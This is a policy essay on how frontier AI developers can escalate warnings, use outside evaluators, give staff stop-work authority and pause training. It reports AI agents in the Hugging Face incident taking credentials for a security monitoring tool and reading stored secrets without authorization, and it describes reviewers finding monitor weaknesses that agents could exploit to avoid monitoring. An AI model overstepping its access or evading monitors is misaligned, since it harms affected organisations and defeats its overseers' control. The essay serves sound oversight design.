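### A route for an urgent warning

A person or monitoring software may be the first to notice a problem. A person shouldn't have to decide whether it counts as security, safety or alignment, because early in the Hugging Face case the answer would have been unclear. With one address for all three, people can report a problem without classifying it. The company's agents shouldn't be able to read messages sent there. A suspect model with access to staff messages could follow the discussion about itself, and on 19 July OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for its security monitoring tool.

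Someone on call then triages the alert by checking whether it is false and searching for similar earlier reports. Closing a case is the riskiest thing that person can do, because nobody senior will then hear about it. Two people from different teams should have to agree to close it, and the case should reopen automatically after a few days unless they renew the decision. If they can't show that the alert is false, they should be able to stop the affected work immediately. Evaluation runs are among the least disruptive work for a developer to stop.

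Several people should each be able to convene the deciding group, for example the heads of safety, security and alignment research and whoever is on call. None should need a superior's consent, and no superior should be able to cancel the meeting. At NASA's Marshall center before the 1986 Challenger accident, and in Houston before the 2003 Columbia accident, one manager was enough to keep a concern from going further. If this arrangement leads to too many meetings, the company should tighten the criteria for calling one rather than take the right away from whoever used it.

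The group also has to be reachable. Suppose it has five members and each answers the phone at short notice 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five will then answer only about 33 per cent of the time. If each member has a deputy who is equally and independently reachable, the chance of reaching either the member or the deputy for all five positions rises to about 82 per cent.

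| Rule for a valid meeting | No deputies | One deputy for each member |
|---|---|---|
| All five seats filled | 33% | 82% |
| Any three of the five filled | 94% | 99.9% |

People are harder to reach on some days than others, though. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, the last at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If the chance of reaching each person drops to 50 per cent, at least three of five members will be available half the time. If each member has a deputy, at least three of the five places can be filled 90 per cent of the time. Deputies need written authority to stop work so that they can act without first reaching the person they are replacing. The developer could let a smaller group stop work but require the full group to restart it.

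One page is enough to start the meeting. It should describe what people saw and when, what the suspect model is doing now and what it can access, and the most likely innocent and dangerous explanations. It should also list the options, including one that staff can carry out within the hour, and name anyone who disagrees with the recommendation.

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but half an hour for triage, four hours to convene and 24 hours to decide would be workable. If the affected work has already stopped, the group can use its full day without the danger growing. If the group doesn't decide in time, the work should stay stopped and the case should go to the board. This default gives opponents of a project a reason to stall, so the board has to receive the case quickly and be able to settle it.

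Someone who isn't arguing for either side should record the decision the same day, whether it is to carry on or to stop. The record should cover who decided, what evidence they had, which options they rejected, who dissented and when they will review the decision. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder) reports that METR also wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

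### What developers have published

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the closest thing to a standing emergency committee in the developers' published policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. That committee also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI (2026).

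The framework has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. It doesn't specify who may ask for the fast track or how quickly the group must answer. To prevent a "filibuster", the framework also lets leaders decide without the group. That is sensible when they want to stop something immediately, but it also lets them continue without hearing the objections. OpenAI could require the group's advice for decisions to continue but not for decisions to stop.

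At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, make the decisions and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, so no single person can block a report. The board hears promptly about a confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk, and gets a summary of all reports every quarter. But this channel is for breaches, so a worrying result that breaks no rule doesn't clearly belong in it. Lawrence Mulloy had much the same reason for not calling his superior about the O-rings.

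| Step | OpenAI's time limit | Anthropic's time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hear about an automated alert | 30 minutes, as a goal | None published |
| Staff show that a severe alert is false, or pause | 30 minutes | None published |
| Senior group or officer considers the warning | "Urgently" on the fast track | None published |
| Chief executive decides | None published | None published |
| Board hears | None published | "Promptly" for a serious confirmed breach |
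| Company publishes an analysis of a much riskier internal model | None published | 30 days |
| Outside reviewers comment on a risk report | None published | 30 days, as a request |

OpenAI set its two half-hour limits after the Hugging Face attack, and they apply to alerts from the software that reads models' reasoning. If a similar limit had applied to the security alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the test by 12:33 UTC. The agents started reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. It has promised to define who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart after a misalignment incident.

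In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework does not specify which of them would act, and it sets no deadline.

All three companies probably have internal procedures that they don't publish, and OpenAI mentions an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that it is now extending to misalignment. Still, OpenAI's published time limits give an on-call engineer half an hour to resolve a severe alert but set no deadline for the executives and directors who would make the larger decisions.

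## Standing outside experts

Almost everyone who would handle an urgent warning at a frontier developer works for the company, and many of them would lose money if it stopped development. Outside experts could check their judgement, but only if the company agrees terms with the experts before it needs their help. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after pointing out gaps in the data.

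### Advising, verifying and deciding

An outside panel can advise the company's leaders, verify what the company claims, or make the decision itself. Each job needs different preparation.

| Job | What the panel produces | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An opinion on what to do | Members from several fields, a clear question, the briefing papers the leaders get, and a right to publish its advice later |
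| Verify | A finding on whether the company's claims are true | Accounts on internal systems, private interviews with staff, time for its own tests, and a right to publish unwelcome results |
| Decide | An answer the company has to follow | A contract or law that gives it this power, a precise question, a quorum and a deadline |

Any panel needs signed confidentiality terms, enough members on call to meet on a weekend, and pay that doesn't depend on the verdict. Some members also need security clearance if the evidence might include classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers. Governments often take months to grant clearance, so a developer can't count on getting it during a critical period.

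### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

A data monitoring board is an independent committee that follows a drug trial's results while the sponsor, typically the drug's maker, can't see them. It usually has three to seven members, mostly doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. A statistician from outside the sponsor's team prepares the results for the board, split by treatment. A charter written before the trial starts sets out when the board meets and what would lead it to recommend stopping the trial. The sponsor still makes the final decision.

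In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, on about 15,000 patients. On 30 November its chief executive told investors it was one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later, on a Saturday, the trial's outside safety board reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug had died, compared with 51 taking the standard drug alone. If torcetrapib had made no difference, a split that uneven would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

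Pfizer could have refused, but it would then have had to justify itself to regulators, hospitals and probably courts. A panel that can only advise may therefore have a lot of influence if it has the best evidence and others will find out what it recommended. AI developers would struggle to get evidence as good, because a panel judging a model's alignment has no comparison group, whereas Pfizer's board compared deaths in two nearly equal groups of patients.

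Sponsors sometimes disagree with their boards. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board wrote to the company and to American health officials that this figure relied on outdated data and newer results suggested between 69 and 74 per cent. Shortly after midnight the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government body that helped run the trial, made the board's concern public. AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 per cent two days later.

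The final figure was closer to the company's than to the bottom of the board's range, and the public quarrel may have damaged confidence in a good vaccine. But the board could correct a misleading claim only because it reported to somebody besides the company. An AI developer's panel should also report to a second body, such as the developer's board of directors or a regulator.

### Britain's SAGE in early 2020

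The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, is a closer model than a monitoring board for a panel that has to advise on an unfamiliar danger. A monitoring board answers a narrow question with data it knows well. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, roughly a week before Britain confirmed its first cases, and went on to meet more than 100 times.

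The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in November 2025 that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, had given high-quality advice at extreme pace, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by not setting clear objectives. SAGE advised on science, not economics or policy, so it could estimate a measure's effect on infections but couldn't say whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An AI developer should therefore tell its panel what risk it is willing to accept, or explicitly ask the panel for its own view.

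Hallett also wanted a broader range of expertise. She recommended that the government recruit SAGE's experts openly and include representatives from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In her earlier report, on preparations before the pandemic, she had criticized groupthink among scientific advisers and said they lacked the freedom to express differing views. An AI developer's panel would have a similar weakness if it included only alignment researchers. The panel would also need people who know security, the company's operations and how organizations fail.

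SAGE's advice changed quickly in March, but perhaps not quickly enough. On 13 March its members concluded that the data reaching their modellers were five to seven days old, so Britain probably had more cases than they had thought. If infections double every three or four days, data that old understate them by a factor of about two to five. On 16 March SAGE advised stricter social distancing as soon as possible, and the government announced a lockdown a week later. Hallett cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 per cent of the total.

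That number depends on the model's assumptions, and ministers were responsible for much of the delay. Some of it came from a worry that people would tire of restrictions if they started too early. Hallett found that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. Outside scientists couldn't easily challenge the reasoning, because the government didn't publish most of SAGE's minutes until late May. An AI panel would have the same trouble with old data if it relied on weekly briefings, so it should have direct access to monitoring records.

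### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

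Both companies also said that evaluators should control what they publish. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

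Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier, which so far includes only METR, have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

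Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This right soon became relevant, when Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment of the company.

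OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table shows the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
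| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run in its first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers without detection, with six people over four months | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, a research nonprofit, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
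| Goodfire, an interpretability company, at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, but they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027, so access may improve.

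### What two reviewers found in three weeks

On 22 October METR and Redwood published a pilot review of the software that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One person from each organization spent three weeks trying to defeat it, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several new vulnerabilities, at least one of which agents could have used to avoid monitoring. In a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, a METR employee also found several weaknesses.

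The review is good evidence that a small outside team can find faults quickly, even when a company has strong reasons to look for them itself. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. Repairs to monitoring software can fail or open new holes, so a contract for this kind of review should include a return visit, scheduled before the first one begins. When the company's leaders decide whether to continue, they should treat an unchecked repair as unfinished.

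### What the White House Accord asks for

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This was one of four measures in the one-page document. Signing was voluntary, and the companies didn't agree on how the reviews should work.

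A company could therefore keep the promise with a short, narrow review by a firm of its choice. OpenAI has already cited the Accord to explain its November agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter with stricter minimum conditions. It says evaluators should control their findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation. Amodei went further in November by making embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation.

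### Capture, delay, leaks and scarcity

An evaluator that depends on a company for access may avoid offending it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Money can have the same effect. METR accepts no payment for this work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The evaluators' open letter argues against this kind of tie. Evaluators' pay would be more credibly independent of their verdict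 if it came from a fund that every developer paid into, and if a developer couldn't end the contract early.

Staff also have to feel able to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, including the safety researcher Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they communicated with the evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other staff may now say less to evaluators. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

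Outside experts can still be independent under these conditions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic kept working with METR afterward. Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, is less reassuring. David Beim, a Columbia University professor who studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found its examiners too deferential to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though developers may resist it because they fear leaks.

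How quickly outside experts can report depends mostly on preparation. Pfizer's board could report on a Saturday because its statistician already had the data, whereas METR and Redwood spent part of their six days at OpenAI asking for missing transcripts. Evaluators who already have accounts, computers and contacts inside the company could start work within the hour.

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching evaluators would discourage employees from speaking openly. Anthropic has found a better solution. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team inside the company can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How we protect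 confidential information* (2026) also describes controls such as approved devices and limits on which transcripts each researcher can see. Some risk remains. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and that it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

The company that hosts the experts can also leak findings. In 2015 Orexigen, which sold an obesity drug, published early trial results that were supposed to stay confidential. The results suggested that the drug protected the heart, but the benefit largely disappeared as more data arrived, and the researchers ended the trial early. Confidentiality terms should therefore bind the company as well, so that it can't publicize one favourable finding while the evaluators are still working.

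The shortage of outside experts may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. By a rough calculation, six people each reading 1,000 agent decisions every working day for a month would cover about one in 7,600 of the billion that Anthropic's software analysed in August 2026. They can achieve more by testing such software, as the reviewers did at OpenAI, but they also have to check incidents, training methods and company promises.

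METR has raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so money is no longer its main constraint, but training people takes longer than raising funds. METR and Apollo Research already do much of this work across the industry, and a ban on working at two companies would stretch them further. A developer could pay now to train specialists from universities and security firms, and agree with its rivals on which experts each company may call on in an emergency. If every company lists the same dozen experts, most will be unavailable when several companies have a crisis at once.

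### Whether an outsider can stop the work

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced cover access, redaction and publication, but none lets an evaluator halt a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model from internal use. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company's leaders and then the public, which may be enough for a slow problem but could take too long in a critical period. Publication isn't always allowed, either. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, and those results could matter most.

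Some outside bodies in other fields can stop work. In the United States, an ethics board has to approve a drug trial before it starts and can suspend it afterwards. Bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices, but they don't always do so in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had been too slow to act.

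A veto would give a developer a stronger reason to choose a lenient evaluator, the problem Westover expects with safety cases. A panel with a permanent veto would also make decisions about competition and national security, which it may not be equipped to judge.

A short hold would be easier to accept. A developer could let its embedded evaluators stop one training run or one internal use of a model for 72 hours, and only the board could end the hold sooner. The evaluators would have to give their reasons in writing, and a longer stop would need the company's agreement. By the earlier arithmetic, a weak suspicion justifies a stop this brief, and a mistaken stop would delay one project by three days.

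## Authority for any employee to stop work

Employees will often notice a problem before any outside evaluator does. Stop-the-line authority is the right of any worker to halt an operation immediately without a manager's approval. An engineer with this authority could stop a misbehaving AI agent first and explain afterwards. Carmakers, oil companies and airlines have used versions of it for decades, with very uneven results.

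### Toyota's andon cord

The best-known example is Toyota's andon cord, a rope beside the assembly line that any worker can pull when they notice a fault. A lamp on a signboard shows which station needs help, and a team leader hurries there while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if the fault remains when the line reaches a fixed position, where each worker should have finished one complete job.

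LeanBlog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives Toyota's two reasons for the delay. It gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and if the line does halt, all the stations are at the same point in their work, which makes restarting easier. Spare cars between sections let the rest of the factory keep working when one section stops.

Most pulls of the cord don't stop the line, because the worker and the team leader fix the fault in time. According to Gemba Academy, workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant had about 55 seconds per car and pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles.

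Workers at Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, rarely used a similar system. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that they pulled the cord about twice a week, compared with 2,000 times at one Toyota plant. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening the plant and had team leaders ready to respond. The usual explanation is a long history of mistrust between workers and managers. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have compared how many faults each plant had.

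Most of the cost of an andon cord is the staff who answer it. Toyota has about one team leader for every eight workers, according to LeanBlog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012). When nobody needs help, the leaders look into the causes of earlier pulls.

### Oil rigs and cockpits

Oil companies call their version stop-work authority, and it has no built-in delay. *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), by the Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates industrial accidents, describes the rules that American regulators added for offshore work in 2013. Under these rules, anyone who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm must stop the work. One named person on each rig or platform then decides when work can resume.

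Airlines train junior crew to challenge the captain as part of crew resource management. Many also require a captain to abandon a landing if the other pilot calls for it, though crews still land from most unstable approaches. According to *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), some courses made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but researchers haven't found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety.

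### The Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was sealing a well called Macondo so that the rig could leave. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to hold back the oil and gas. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that all three companies had stop-work programmes.

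That evening the crew tested the cement. Two pipes into the well should have shown the same pressure, but one showed none and the other showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded, and at about 7.45 p.m. concluded that the cement had passed.

At 8.52 BP's supervisor on the rig discussed the test by phone with a BP engineer on shore. According to the engineer's account in the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), he told the supervisor that a properly arranged test couldn't give those two readings. The supervisor was satisfied with the test, and the engineer, who felt he lacked the full context, didn't press the point. At 9.42 the crew noticed that the well was flowing, and the gas exploded minutes later. Eleven people died, and almost five million barrels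 of oil leaked over the next 87 days.

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) lists the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause, but the investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about all the anomalies of the previous two days. They also found that BP hadn't told Transocean about several of its decisions or the risks they added. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers understood the danger before the Challenger launch but had no right to stop the countdown.

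Money also influenced how managers responded to proposed precautions. When a contractor proposed an extra cleaning run on the day of the blowout, a BP manager replied, "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed".

The Chemical Safety Board thinks the 2013 rules repeat weaknesses in the stop-work programmes that BP and Transocean already had. The rules make stopping work a duty, so a worker can be criticised for stopping a job or blamed for not stopping it. The rules also apply only when danger is imminent, but the Board thinks the loss of one critical safeguard should be enough to stop work. Britain and Norway impose no duty to stop, and Norwegian safety representatives aren't liable for the losses a halt causes.

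Contractors are in the weakest position to stop work. They made up 118 of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon. After a fatal explosion on a Black Elk Energy platform in 2012, investigators reported that contractors hadn't stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs.

### How often people stop work, and why they stay silent

Surveys suggest that people often say nothing when they see a problem at work. In 2010 the RAD Group, an American safety consultancy, surveyed workers in several industries, who said they stepped in about 39 per cent of the time when they saw an unsafe act or condition. The firm sells training in speaking up, and workers' memories of such moments aren't reliable, so the figure is only a rough guide. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom had at least once felt unable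 to raise an important concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers.

SHRM, an association for human resources managers, lists other reasons workers don't speak up, such as being new to a crew and hearing from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it". There is also a bystander effect, where everyone assumes somebody else will speak.

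Havinga and colleagues studied a water company where stopping work was easy. One of them spent three months at the company and accompanied six repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it to a crew with better equipment or more people. The crews didn't have to justify stopping and considered it normal work. Safety checklists led to a stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Five of the six crews considered some checklist items impossible to meet, but they kept working because any other crew would have faced the same problem.

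This is a small study of fairly routine repairs, but it suggests that people stop more readily when the job can continue in a safer way. The alternative is the title of an earlier study by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. People in their focus groups worried about job security and other people's reactions, and said a written policy helped because workers could point to it.

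### What staff at AI developers can stop now

Under the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies described so far, executives, named officers or committees decide whether to stop work. None of the policies gives every employee that right. OpenAI's half-hour rule for severe alerts comes closest. A company may grant wider authority in unpublished internal rules.

OpenAI has a system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. A researcher or an automated monitor can withdraw permission, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, output stops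 by default, according to Mint's *How OpenAI's New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk*.

OpenAI hasn't published how often anyone has used this authority or how many stops were mistaken. It's also unclear from the public descriptions whether a researcher may stop another team's job, which is the case that matters most.

### Designing a cord for an AI developer

A developer would first have to decide how much one employee can stop, and for how long. Suppose 500 people can stop the main training run, and each does so by mistake once every ten years. That makes 50 mistaken stops a year, about one a week. If a reviewer lifts each stop within half an hour, the run loses at most 25 hours a year, about 0.3 per cent of its time. If each stop lasts 72 hours, the run loses 3,600 hours, or 41 per cent. A developer could therefore let a few embedded evaluators impose a three-day hold, but not its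 whole workforce.

The limits below are judgements, and they use the same deadlines as the escalation route described earlier.

| What one employee halts | When it stops | Review within | Who can keep it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment, test or agent | At once | 30 minutes | Two people from different teams |
| A fleet of agents | At once | 30 minutes | On-call staff, until the deciding group meets |
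| A large training run | After 30 minutes, unless responders resolve the concern. At once if the model can use tools | 4 hours | The deciding group |
| A release | At once, by holding the launch | 24 hours | The deciding group |

Toyota's short delay suits a training run in which the model can't act on anything outside, because little changes in half an hour. It is too long for agents, which can break into another system in that time. The delay also works only if someone comes, so a developer needs enough trained responders at night and at weekends, with time between alarms to trace the causes of earlier ones.

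The Deepwater Horizon crew had the right to stop work but lacked the information they needed to use it. A developer could copy Toyota's signboard as well as its stop cord, by showing staff every open alert and every safeguard that is out of service. Anyone should be able to stop a job because its monitoring has failed, even if the model has done nothing wrong. Contractors should have this right too, and nobody should be required to use it, so that people don't hide concerns to avoid blame for not acting on them.

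Some employees might use the cord to protest, perhaps against a military contract or the pace of AI development. A disgruntled employee, a rival's informant or an agent with stolen credentials might also use it. The company can require a physical security key, record who stopped what and why, and require a second person to agree before anyone repeats a stop on the same evidence. As with the deciding group, restarting should take more authority than stopping, because a wrongful stop delays work by at most a day before someone reviews it, while a wrongful restart could let a dangerous model continue.

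The promise not to punish anyone for recommending an unnecessary pause should also cover people who stop work by mistake. SHRM quotes advice that someone who still considers a job unsafe after the review should move to other work "with absolutely no retribution". The developer can also make stopping feel more like the water crews' handovers, for example by continuing the suspended task on an older model or in a more tightly sealed environment.

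### What staff can do without the authority

Employees who can't stop work can still report a danger. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, but monthly updates are too slow for a decision that must be made within days.

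The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors and would stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections. Both measures protect people who disclose a danger but do not give them a right to halt the work.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail.

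Some employees resign instead. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* mentions that a few researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit in 2026, warning that AI could soon be able to destroy humanity. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone who understood it. Threatening to resign is more powerful when nearly all employees do it, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

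The largest collective statement so far is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which appeared shortly after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 1,224 signatories and reproduced an earlier tally by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

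| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed the letter, but xAI was conspicuously missing. The staff totals probably include many people who don't work on AI research, and Mowshowitz thinks a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter played down the chance that AI destroys civilization.

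The letter shows that concern about the speed of AI research extends well beyond the safety teams. It is weaker evidence that staff would act against their leaders' wishes, because Anthropic's signatories included its chief executive.

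## Carrying out a pause in training or deployment

People with the authority to pause work also need to agree in advance on what a pause includes. It can cover at least six activities, and a developer can halt one while the others continue. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations went on.

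### What a developer can stop

The restart times below are rough judgements, and they assume that staff prepared for the stop.

| Activity | What staff do | What the company loses | How quickly it can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Save the model and free the chips | Work since the last save, and time on the cluster | Hours, if the hardware and software haven't changed |
| Reinforcement learning | Cut the agents off from networks, copy the logs, shut down the environments | Unfinished tasks, and time on the cluster | Hours to weeks, depending on how many environments need repairs |
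| Internal use | Withdraw the model and give its work to an older one | Research speed, and the time spent reviewing what the model did | Minutes, once leaders agree |
| Release | Postpone the launch | Sales, and perhaps a lead over rivals | At once |
| Existing customers' access | Send their requests to an older model | Revenue and customers' trust | Hours |
| Research as a whole | Stop experiments and reassign staff | Progress, and possibly some of the staff | Weeks |

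Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the easiest kind of training to stop. Staff regularly save checkpoints, which contain the model's weights, the state of the software that adjusts them, and the run's place in the training data. If they save one every hour, an abrupt stop loses at most an hour of computing. The model normally has no tools at this stage, so it can do little harm while staff shut the run down properly.

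Reinforcement learning is harder to stop safely because the model may be running code in thousands of separate environments. If staff suspect the agents of misbehaving, they should first cut off network access and cancel passwords. They should then copy the logs and the contents of the environments before deleting them, because investigators need that evidence.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each remaining kind of work. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, it had not yet moved a significant number of these jobs to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes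 sense because that work produces the evidence for ending a pause.

Withdrawing a model from internal use takes seconds with a system like OpenAI's Control Room, but the company needs an older model ready to replace it. Staff should also mark everything the suspect model wrote after a chosen date, so reviewers can find it later.

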